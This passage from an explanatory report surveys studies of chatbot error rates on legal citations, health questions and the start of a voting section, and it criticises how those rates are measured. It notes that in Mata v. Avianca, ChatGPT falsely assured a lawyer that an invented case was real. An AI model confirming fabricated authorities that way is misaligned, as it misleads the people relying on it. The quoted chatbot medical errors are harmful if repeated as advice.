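A consistency check can miss many errors. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test for software that checks citations. In doing so, they took 300 of Dahl and colleagues' published answers about central holdings, one per case, and read them against the opinions in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. Where they could, they picked answers that the original study had labeled as not hallucinated, and 115 of the 300 had that label. Only 42 of the 300 were correct. Even if all 42 were among the 115, the other 73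 answers that had passed the consistency check (63 percent) were wrong.

The 300 answers came from four models of varying quality, so 42 in 300 is not the accuracy rate of any one model. It probably overstates their average accuracy, because Liu and colleagues favored consistent answers. On SimpleQA's short questions, an answer that a model repeats often is more likely to be right, but for holdings, agreement between two answers from these older models was only weak evidence that they were correct. Testers who rely on agreement instead of an answer key will badly undercount errors.

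The range of 58 to 88 percent covers only questions graded against a key, so the problem with self-contradiction does not touch it.

### Citations in documents that ChatGPT drafts

People with lawsuits are more likely to ask for a document that cites court opinions than to ask who wrote one. Liu and colleagues also tested this use. They collected real court filings that contained AI hallucinations and reconstructed prompts that might have produced the filings. One is a request for an objection, supported by relevant cases, to a judge's recommendation against waiving a plaintiff's court fees. It lists the facts about her income, joint bank account and home.

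They gave 92 such prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name did not match the volume and page. For instance, one citation gave the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with a volume and page that belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

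About 25 percent of the early GPT-3.5 citations failed. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, a difference too large to put down to chance. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the researchers' summary for general readers, concludes that free and low-cost models are probably not improving on this measure. GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and the experiment did not include any GPT-6 model.

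Liu and colleagues do not say whether the models could search the web. This is a serious gap, because a model that finds a case online is less likely to make up its citation. The older models are no longer available in the ChatGPT app, so the researchers probably used the API, perhaps without search. If so, the 6.57 percent rate applies to GPT-5.1 without search, and people using the free app in late 2025 may have received fewer invented cases.

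The choice of prompts probably biases the rates in the same direction. Every prompt came from a filing in which a model had already made an error, so the set may over-represent topics with few well-known precedents.

The definition of a hallucination, on the other hand, misses many errors. A citation passes if the case exists and the name matches, even if the page number is wrong, the quotation is made up or the case stands for something else. Liu and colleagues therefore call their rates a conservative lower bound. Demir's results suggest that newer models can also attach the wrong rule to a real case.

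Even a low error rate per citation can leave many documents with a bad citation. With 92 prompts and eight models, the experiment produced 736 documents, with about 11 citations each. If errors were independent, a document with 11 citations would have a 13 percent chance of containing at least one bad citation at GPT-4o's lowest error rate, and a 53 percent chance at GPT-5.1's rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which makes checking slower for a clerk or an opposing lawyer. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other opinions, compared with 105 for one of the GPT-4o releases.

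The 6.57 percent error rate is not directly comparable with Dahl and colleagues' 58 percent, so the two figures do not show that models became nine times more reliable. GPT-3.5 appears in both studies, with an error rate of 69 percent in one and about 25 percent in the other. The studies may have used different releases of it, but most of the gap must come from what they measured. Dahl and colleagues picked cases at random, and the model had to answer about each one. In a drafting task, the model picks the cases and can stick to famous ones that it reproduces well. Dahl and colleagues also asked for facts about the case, whereas Liu and colleagues checked only that the case existed under the right name.

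### Precedents and statutes

Both of those studies concern case law, but many legal questions depend on statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) offer a rare direct comparison of the two. They gave 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams to GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, using three kinds of prompt, and collected 189 answers. A law school graduate then checked every mention of a statute or precedent and marked it as a hallucination if the name or number was wrong, or if the quoted content contradicted the source.

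| Type of authority | Mentions | Hallucinated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 2,575 | 381 | 14.8% |
| Precedents | 441 | 295 | 66.9% |

The direction of the result fits the earlier account of rare facts. A country has a limited number of major codes, and textbooks, websites and court opinions repeatedly quote their articles. It has far more court decisions, most of which few people mention. Japanese precedents may be especially rare in the training text of American models.

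The size of the gap is less certain. For a third of the answers, the prompt included the text of the relevant statutes, which the models could copy, but no prompt included the text of precedents. A single annotator made all the judgments. The models are also old by now; the newest dates from April 2025.

Supplying the statutes lowered the share of hallucinated mentions from 30.8 to 22.8 percent for o3 and from 17.6 to 5.1 percent for Claude 3 Opus, compared with a prompt that had sample answers but no statutes. GPT-4o's share barely changed, going from 11.5 to 10.2 percent.

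GPT-4o's low hallucination rate per mention needs careful reading, because a model can keep its hallucination count low by citing almost nothing. Given only the question, GPT-4o mentioned 103 authorities across its 21 answers, while o3 mentioned 681. Citing so little is a poor strategy in a bar exam, and law professors scored GPT-4o's answers under that prompt at about 16 out of 100, compared with about 30 for o3's.

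### How people without lawyers ask

Questions about random federal cases and bar exam essays are very different from the ones a tenant or a dismissed worker would ask. A tenant might ask a simple factual question such as "What is the most a landlord in California can charge as a security deposit?" Since July 1, 2024, the answer has been one month's rent, or two for some small landlords. Before then, it was two months' rent for an unfurnished home.

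A real tenant might type something more like "New place, landlord wants two months deposit, says everyone does it. Is that allowed?" The answer depends on the state, which the question leaves out. Texas law, for instance, sets no limit. A model that replies "Yes, two months is the legal maximum" wrongly assumes the tenant lives in California and applies California's old rule. The best response asks where the tenant lives, or explains that the limit depends on the state and gives the rule for more than one.

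In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that the leading legal benchmarks miss this difficulty altogether. The benchmark questions present the relevant facts in order and leave out the irrelevant ones, which is work a lawyer normally does for a client. They argue that the scores therefore show the upper bound of a model's performance, while people without lawyers need to know the lower bound.

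A layperson's question can differ from a benchmark's in several ways. The key fact may be in the middle of a long story, where language models have tended to overlook it, or it may be missing. In one experiment, models filled such gaps with an assumption, without saying so, 41.1 percent of the time. The question may also rest on a popular misconception about the law, such as a false belief about what a landlord may do. Finally, it may contain typing errors, which reduced the accuracy of 2023 models by 20 to 33 percent on a range of tasks.

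To test the argument, Lou and Shin rewrote some multiple-choice questions from a law school benchmark to read more like questions from people without lawyers, and three models performed worse on them. This supports their view, but the experiment was small and tested reasoning, so it gives no error rate for factual questions about deposits or notice periods. Most of the other evidence they cite is about language models in general, and some of it is about models several generations old. Current models may well handle a rambling story or a few typos better.

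Lou and Shin cite figures showing that about three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed each year in US state courts involve at least one side without a lawyer. In New York's eviction cases in 2013, 98 percent of tenants had no lawyer.

None of the error rates above can fill this gap. Everyday questions about tenancy, employment and benefits mostly depend on statutes and official guidance, which models reproduce better than precedents, so 58 percent is surely too high. The answers also depend on place and date, and the rules change often, so outdated answers and answers for the wrong state are likely to be a bigger problem than invented authorities, much as they are for voting. This is an inference from how the errors arise, but it would not be hard to test. A tester could take a few dozen rules on deposits, notice periods, final paychecks and benefit appeals, ask about each both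 plainly and in a layperson's words, and have a housing or employment lawyer write the answer key. Conversations like those that British chatbot users shared with JUSTICE would be a good source for the layperson's wording.

People without lawyers also have more trouble checking an answer. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeals briefs filed before ChatGPT existed and could not find 2,854 of them, about 10 percent, in the free database CourtListener. Most of these were references to numbered documents in the paid databases Westlaw and Lexis. Someone who searches only CourtListener will therefore suspect that some real cases are fake, and so will a tester who uses it as the only answer key. But in Canada, a free public database covers nearly all recent decisions, and a tribunal there has remarked that a simple search is enough to confirm that a case exists.

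### Invented cases in court filings

Invented citations became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in federal court in Manhattan. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, it answered yes. Dahl and colleagues later measured this same tendency to answer yes. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his ruling that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

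Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer in Paris, has kept a public database of such incidents since April 2025. It covers decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out cases where only the opposing party alleged this, but includes some where the court suspected AI use and could not confirm it. Coverage is best for the United States because its court records are easier to search.

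*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026. Eleven months earlier it had 712, about 90 percent of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Many others involve lawyers, and a few involve judges. In May 2026, for example, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order that contained fabricated citations and barred the prosecutor involved from appearing before it for six months.

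Invented citations are the most common error, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). Most of the decisions do not identify the model. Those that do name ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, as well as the AI tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis, so specialist legal products can also make these errors.

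These counts don't measure how often models make errors, because an incident enters the database only if someone uses a model to prepare a filing, the model makes an error, and the person fails to catch it. A judge or opponent must then notice the error, the judge must write about it, and Charlotin must find the decision. Suppose people prepare 100,000 filings with chatbots, a tenth of the filings contain an invented case, half of the filers catch it, and one in ten of the remaining errors ends up in the database. The database would then contain 500 incidents. If people prepared twice as many filings with chatbots and the share containing an invented case fell by half, the total would still be 500.

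The count also depends on which cases are included. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached a hundred cases for the United Kingdom in October by including suspected as well as confirmed cases.

The trend in hallucinated filings is also open to dispute. Liu and colleagues write that they are growing steadily, but their graph shows a cumulative total, which cannot fall. Charlotin's figures for the first three quarters of 2026, as Robert reports them, were 462, 435 and 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and considers the total fairly small.

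He may be right, but some of the decline could come from a delay in finding decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 for earlier years. The database had only 712 entries at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin apparently found more than 200 older decisions afterward. The counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way. Judges may also have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them.

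Calculating an error rate requires a count of filings as well as a count of errors. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) looked for invalid case citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and were surprised to find no spike. Judges have documented hundreds of cases invented by models from 2025 alone, so the finding suggests that invented cases were still a small share of all the faulty citations that courts receive. Stanford HAI reports that more than a third of the civil suits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use.

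Sobel and colleagues point out that humans are bad at citation too. Liu and colleagues' citation-checking software happened to flag more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in appeals briefs between 2012 and 2021, such as "216 F.3d 659" where the correct volume was 276. The drafting experiment would have counted the same mistake as a hallucination, because the volume and page no longer match the name of the case. It is therefore unknown how GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57 percent compares with the human error rate, which would have to be measured on the same 92 documents.

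## Medicine: common health questions, emergencies and medicines

Models score above 90 percent on medical exams, but published failure rates on health questions range from zero to more than 50 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions and grading, since results for a single old model, ChatGPT 3.5, vary almost as widely.

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, tested this chatbot on drug questions from a German hospital and cite its earlier score on a German medical exam. Izadi, Mosavari and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, asked it common questions about weight-loss surgery. Tiller and colleagues included it in their audit of five chatbots for *BMJ Open*, and TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* reports what share of its answers were problematic.

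| Test of ChatGPT 3.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Pharmacology questions in the second German state exam | 94.7% correct |
| 40 common questions about weight-loss surgery, each asked twice | No incorrect answers |
| 70 drug questions, nearly all from doctors | Factual errors in 33–56% of answers, depending on the evaluator |
| 50 health prompts designed to strain chatbots | 52% of answers problematic |

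The model scored 66.7 percent overall on that exam and did best in pharmacology. Newer models do well across subjects. In February and March 2025, Meyer, Karay and colleagues gave three free chatbots 200 multiple-choice questions from a German test for medical students (*Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, 2025). DeepSeek got 96 percent right, Gemini 94 percent and ChatGPT 92.5 percent. The students averaged 35 percent, though many were early in their studies.

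Patients, unlike exam writers, rarely supply all the relevant findings. In a *JAMA Network Open* study described in Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, researchers gave 21 models 29 cases from a medical reference work, revealing each case in stages. With little information, the models jumped to conclusions and were wrong about 80 percent of the time, but they did well once they had the full details. Diagnosis is not a simple factual question, but the result helps explain why exam scores are a poor guide to the answers patients get.

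### Prompts designed to strain the chatbots

Many headlines from 2026 reported that half of chatbots' health answers are problematic, a figure that comes from an audit of models that are now very old. Tiller and colleagues published the audit in April 2026 but ran it in February 2025, on ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2, according to Hedrih (2026) in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*. They designed the prompts to strain the models, a method that the abstract of *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) calls "adversarial-like". The result therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary users got bad answers then or get them now.

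The raters judged 49.6 percent of the 250 responses problematic, including 19.6 percent that they rated highly problematic. The table shows the chatbots' standardized scores by topic, as reported by CIDRAP, with sample questions from Hedrih.

| Topic | Mean score (lower is better) | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | −2.57 | "Are hepatitis B vaccines effective?" |
| Cancer | −2.12 | "Does 5G cause cancer?" |
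| Stem cells | +1.25 | "Is it safe to get a stem cell therapy for Parkinson's disease?" |
| Athletic performance | +3.74 | "Will women ever beat men in an elite marathon?" |
| Nutrition | +4.35 | "Which supplements are best for overall health?" |

The sample questions on vaccines and cancer have settled answers, but the marathon question requires a prediction, and the supplement question can lead a model to list products that most healthy people don't need. The ranking may therefore reflect the kinds of question asked as much as the models' knowledge of each subject.

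The results for open and closed prompts support that reading. Closed prompts produced only nine of the 49 highly problematic responses, but 75 of the 126 that the raters found unproblematic. If the researchers used equal numbers of each, about 32 percent of open responses and 7 percent of closed ones were highly problematic. The 7 percent figure is more relevant to simple factual questions because closed prompts often had one correct answer.

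Some prompts rested on false premises. Cha gives the example "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" The chatbots refused only two of the 250 prompts, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternatives to chemotherapy. Both refusals came from Meta AI, and Tiller considered them reasonable.

News reports got some of the numbers wrong. Cha writes that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous, but highly problematic responses made up one in five of all answers and about two in five of the problematic ones. BMJ Group states that 29 of Grok's 50 responses (58 percent) were highly problematic. TagTeam gives 58 percent as the share of Grok's responses that were problematic to any degree, which is almost certainly right.

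Models of that period also did badly on questions that were not designed to cause errors. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study in which Draelos and colleagues evaluated four chatbots' responses to patients seeking medical advice. The share of problematic responses ranged from 21.6 percent for Claude to 43.2 percent for Llama, and the share of unsafe responses ranged from 5 to 13 percent.

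Chatbots can also repeat false medical claims from the web. In 2024, researchers invented an eye disease called bixonimania and posted fabricated studies of it online, one of which contained the line "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, Cha reports, chatbots were citing the disease to users who described its symptoms. In a *Lancet* study from January 2026, the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10 percent of fabricated claims as true, and the worst accepted more than half.

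### Respiratory questions in July 2026

The best evidence on much newer models and more ordinary questions comes from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots through the companies' own websites. One hundred came from public patient inquiries, and doctors wrote the other 50 as scenarios. A third of the questions were high-risk, meaning the right advice was to call an ambulance or go straight to an emergency department.

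Two respiratory physicians graded the responses without knowing which model had written them. An acceptable response could have minor omissions but no major error. It also had to mention every essential warning sign and recommend care at least as urgent as the answer key required.

| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable responses | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
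| Major factual errors | 2.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Acceptable, low-risk questions only | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Acceptable, high-risk questions only | 78% | 68% | 58% |
| Advice not urgent enough, high-risk questions only | 8% | 16% | 22% |

Most of the unacceptable responses contained no major factual error. Only four of ChatGPT-5.5's responses had one, so at least 14 of its 18 unacceptable responses failed for another reason, such as omitting a warning sign. So did at least 20 of Gemini's 28 unacceptable responses and 28 of Grok's 39. ChatGPT-5.5's 12 percent rate of unacceptable responses therefore reflects mostly omissions and bad judgments about urgency. Its rate of factually wrong answers is probably a little above the 2.7 percent with major errors, since a response could also contain a smaller false statement.

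The difference between the models in major factual errors is less certain than it looks in the table. The 95 percent intervals overlap, at about 1 to 7 percent for ChatGPT-5.5 and 4 to 13 percent for Grok 4.1. Because all three models answered the same questions, Xiao and colleagues could use a more sensitive test, but even with that test the difference was only just statistically significant. The evidence that the models differed in how often they gave acceptable responses is much stronger.

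The overall rates also depend on the mix of questions. Few people who ask a chatbot about a cough need emergency care. If 80 percent of real questions were low-risk, 15 percent moderate and 5 percent high-risk (proportions chosen only for illustration), the share of acceptable answers would rise to about 94 percent for ChatGPT-5.5, 90 percent for Gemini and 85 percent for Grok. But a bad answer to one of the rare high-risk questions can kill. In a survey that Cha cites, 14 percent of people who had used AI for health information said they had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider because of the information they got.

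Two features of the method may have lowered the scores. The prompt asked for "clear and concise language", which could have encouraged models to leave out warnings. When a chatbot asked for more information, the researchers graded that first reply without answering, though a real patient might have answered.

### Asking the same question again

Xiao and colleagues asked every question again about ten days later. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that would lead to the same action as before for 94.0 percent of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 89.3 percent and Grok 4.1 for 84.7 percent. Few answers contradicted the earlier ones outright (one from ChatGPT-5.5, three from Gemini and five from Grok). The companies may have changed their products between the two rounds, so some of the variation may not be random.

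Asking the same question twice would not have exposed most of the bad answers. The published agreement statistics imply that about 15 of ChatGPT-5.5's 18 unacceptable responses were unacceptable again in the second round, as were 21 or 22 of Gemini's 28 and about 28 of Grok's 39. Izadi and colleagues suggest that patients check a chatbot by repeating the question and looking for contradictions. That would catch some errors, but a patient who got the same bad advice twice might trust it more.

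### Dental emergencies in three languages

Bashah, Huixin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, tested five chatbots on medical emergencies in a dentist's office, such as cardiac arrest or a severe allergic reaction. They asked the chatbots 130 questions in three languages on each of seven days in March 2026. The questions were the kind a dentist would ask, and many came from textbook materials, so the test resembles an exam more than a patient's conversation. Graders marked 7.0 percent of the 27,300 responses incorrect.

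| Chatbot | Incorrect, English | Incorrect, Chinese | Incorrect, Arabic | Incorrect, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 4.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 7.9% | 4.7% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.3% | 7.7% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 8.5% |

The large number of responses makes these rates look more precise than they are. Bashah and colleagues report Gemini 3.1's accuracy as 94.8 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, but the chatbot answered only 130 different questions, 42 times each. If the repeats added no information, the margin would be nearly 4 points.

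The differences between languages may also be due to a few questions. ChatGPT-5.2 made 58 more errors in English than in Chinese. Each question appeared 14 times per language, so four questions that it consistently got wrong only in English would account for almost the whole gap. Each language also had different reviewers, some of whom may have graded more strictly than others.

The study gives fairly good evidence that one popular prompting trick makes little difference to accuracy. Half of the prompts told the chatbot that it was an expert, that it should rely on peer-reviewed literature and that a wrong answer could harm a patient. Accuracy was 93.0 percent with these instructions and 92.9 percent without them. The form of the question made more difference, as 5.7 percent of multiple-choice answers were wrong, compared with 8.5 percent of answers to open questions.

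### Averages that hide one bad model

In November 2025, Liu, Tong and colleagues asked five chatbots the same 20 questions about high blood pressure in pregnancy (*Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability*, 2026). An obstetrician found factual inaccuracies in 19 of the 100 responses. Almost all of these came from Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan, which had inaccuracies in 18 of its 20 responses. ByteDance's Doubao had one inaccurate response, and GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek had none.

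The obstetrician's scores were oddly uniform within each model. All 20 of Gemini's responses got 4 out of 5, and 18 of Wenxin Yiyan's 20 got 3. Answers to 20 different questions would normally vary more in quality, so the scores may partly reflect the obstetrician's overall impression of each model. None of the 100 responses seemed likely to harm a patient. But each chatbot answered only 20 questions, so any one of them could still give such responses up to about 14 percent of the time.

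The study of wrist-injury information, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, found a similar pattern. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four inaccurate or misleading responses out of 11, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. The breakdown by model is therefore a better guide to a particular chatbot than the pooled rate.

### Doses and interactions

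Official drug labels settle many questions about doses and interactions, so they are good material for a factual test. The most detailed study, by Krichevsky and colleagues, tested ChatGPT 3.5, an older model. It used 70 consecutive queries that clinicians sent to a drug information center at Hannover Medical School between June and October 2023. More than half concerned drugs that might add to or counteract each other's effects, and 30 percent concerned doses. Nearly all were about a particular patient.

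Three evaluators compared ChatGPT's responses with those from the center's staff. They found factual errors in 33, 46 and 56 percent of ChatGPT's responses, and in 7, 6 and 17 percent of the staff's. The most experienced evaluator found the most errors in both sets.

ChatGPT and the staff also made different kinds of error. ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A patient who took Actrapid for pain could develop dangerously low blood sugar. ChatGPT also recommended monitoring some newer blood thinners with a test that doesn't work for them. The staff's worst errors were omissions, which are classed here as incomplete answers rather than wrong ones. For example, they didn't warn that the blood-pressure drug ramipril can raise potassium to a dangerous level in someone who also takes potassium.

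The size of the gap is uncertain. The evaluators were meant to be blinded, but they correctly identified the chatbot's response in at least 69 of 70 cases, perhaps partly because it was usually more than twice as long. They also agreed poorly on which responses contained errors. In a Danish study that Krichevsky and colleagues cite, evaluators who were neither blinded nor independent rated ChatGPT 3.5's responses to similar queries as good as or better than physicians' in 80 percent of cases, and GPT-4's in 98 percent.

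There is little evidence on current models. Xiao and colleagues included 20 questions on respiratory treatment and self-management. ChatGPT-5.5 answered 18 acceptably, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 17, and Grok 4.1 answered 15. Some of the most serious errors involved unsupported advice about prescription drugs or oxygen. Twenty questions are too few to estimate an error rate, and many did not involve a dose. A better test would cover maximum doses, missed doses and common interactions for several dozen widely used medicines, and a pharmacist would write the answer key from the official labels.

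### Medical references

Newer models can still invent sources for their medical claims. In the rosacea study, ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18 and 50 percent of the references it supplied, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated between 10 and 58 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 percent of the questions, which limited how many it could invent but left readers little to check.

Other studies have found no invented sources. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* reports that all the chatbots' links led to real organizations or journals, although some US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pages later stopped working. One likely reason for the difference is that a chatbot can copy a link from a page it has just retrieved, whereas a model citing from memory has to reproduce the authors, title, journal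 and year. Another may be that vaccine information appears on many well-known sites.

In Tiller and colleagues' audit, the models' references had a median completeness score of 40 percent. A medical claim with a fabricated reference may still be true, but a patient can't check it in the easiest way, by looking up the reference.

### HealthBench

Companies often cite HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to write 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 criteria for grading the responses. A model applies these criteria, and OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

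HealthBench scores a response by the share of possible points it earns on a set of criteria, so a model's score is not the share of questions it got right. For example, hypothetical criteria for a question about how much acetaminophen to take for a fever might award 5 points each for giving the correct daily limit, warning the user to count other products that contain the drug, asking about liver disease and explaining when to see a doctor. A response that gave only the correct limit would score 25 percent without making any false statements. Serious mistakes can subtract points, but the total doesn't show whether a model lost points through errors or omissions.

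LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 33.1 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, as of June 2026. This score does not mean that two thirds of its responses were wrong. The same model scored 60.5 in July on HealthBench Professional, a newer version based on clinicians' work. Both scores are adjusted for length, since longer responses can satisfy more criteria. LLM Reference cautions against comparing OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's, because Anthropic scores HealthBench differently. Both scores predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

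OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, performed about as well as the company's best models on a combination of health tests, and substantially better than GPT-5.3 Instant, released two months earlier. But a model can score well on average and still be unreliable. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the worst-case HealthBench scores of models at that time were about a third lower than their average scores. Their weak points included emergencies and conversations where they needed to ask for more information. All three chatbots in the respiratory study also did worst on acute symptoms and emergencies.

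### Clinicians on the same questions

In Krichevsky and colleagues' study, physicians clearly did better than the chatbot, but Izadi and colleagues found the opposite. They put 40 common questions about sleeve gastrectomy, an operation that removes part of the stomach, to 15 clinicians at a hospital in Tehran and to seven chatbots from late 2023. They report that 17.3 percent of the clinicians' answers were incorrect, compared with 5.4 percent of the chatbots'. The published counts give slightly different rates, 18.5 and 5.7 percent, but the gap is large either way.

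The clinicians were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they answered aloud, from memory, in an exam room. If a clinician said "I don't know" or gave no answer, the graders scored the response as completely inaccurate and potentially harmful, although a patient would only have needed to ask someone else. The paper doesn't separate these responses from wrong answers, so the clinicians' true error rate is unknown. If any of them admitted to not knowing, the error rate must be lower than the share of answers that the graders marked incorrect.

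Accuracy also varied with the clinicians' experience. Surgeons still in specialist training gave 85 of the clinicians' 111 incorrect answers. Fully trained surgeons and general practitioners gave the other 26, about 11 percent of those two groups' answers. Among the chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 made no errors, while 12.5 percent of Llama's answers were incorrect. The average scores of the fully trained surgeons and the two ChatGPT versions did not differ significantly.

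Some of the chatbots' errors were also debatable. Bard told patients that they could resume running and heavy lifting in the fourth week after surgery. The Tehran hospital makes patients wait at least eight weeks, but Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree and that protocols range from seven days to six months or more.

The German physicians, by contrast, worked as a team, usually took 30 minutes to two hours per query, and had a senior physician approve each response. Their questions were also harder because they concerned individual patients and often involved several drugs. Both studies tested ChatGPT 3.5, so their opposite results suggest that this model could handle common questions whose answers appear on many websites but not unusual combinations of drugs. They cannot show whether chatbots in general are better or worse than doctors.

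Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) gave physicians more generous conditions when they built HealthBench Professional: unlimited time and web access, and tasks in their own specialty. The physicians scored 43.7, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical professionals. This is a stronger result for the models than the Tehran study, but OpenAI designed the test and a GPT model graded the answers. Physicians may also lose points for short replies that answer the question but omit some of the listed criteria. The scores are not error rates, so they do not show whether the physicians or the models made more false statements.

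Without a chatbot, most patients would use a search engine, read a leaflet or ask a pharmacist rather than consult a team of specialists. Few studies measure how often these everyday sources are wrong. One exception, *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions*, compared ChatGPT's answers in 2023 with the US National Cancer Institute's web page on the same questions. Experts rated all of the institute's answers accurate, compared with 96.9 percent of ChatGPT's.

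### When people use a capable model and still go wrong

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what people concluded after using a model, whereas all of the tests above grade what a model writes. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. Each participant read a description of a patient's symptoms, then had to name conditions that might explain them and choose what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance.

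When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

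The transcripts show that many participants left out important symptoms, as patients might when they don't know which ones matter. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds or more of the conversations, but often alongside irrelevant ones, and participants frequently failed to pick it out. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one response recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

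Most of the failure to name a condition therefore came from the exchange between the person and the model, and better medical knowledge alone would not have fixed it. The choice of care is different, because the models were right only 56.3 percent of the time even with the full description. The models also made ordinary factual errors, such as giving the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain.

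A tester can separate these failures by scoring the model's answer to a complete description, its advice in a conversation with a real person, and that person's final decision. If the answer to the complete description is wrong, the model lacks the knowledge or judgment. If only the advice in the conversation is wrong, the conversation probably left out something the model needed. If only the final decision is wrong, the person missed or rejected good advice.

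The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. A simple factual question also leaves less room for misunderstanding than a set of symptoms, but misunderstanding is still possible. Someone who asks for the daily limit of acetaminophen may get the correct figure and still exceed it because neither the question nor the answer mentioned that their cold medicine contains the same drug.

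## Voting: deadlines, polling places, ballots and candidates

Election rules in the United States vary by state and sometimes by county, and some of the facts a voter needs, such as the candidates' names, apply to only one election. Chatbots now answer the most basic voting questions fairly well, but they do worse on rules that have recently changed and on anything that depends on the voter's exact address.

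### The test of January 2024

In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts met in New York to question five models for the AI Democracy Projects. Angwin and colleagues collected 130 responses to 26 questions. The panels judged 51 percent of the responses inaccurate, 40 percent harmful and 13 percent biased.

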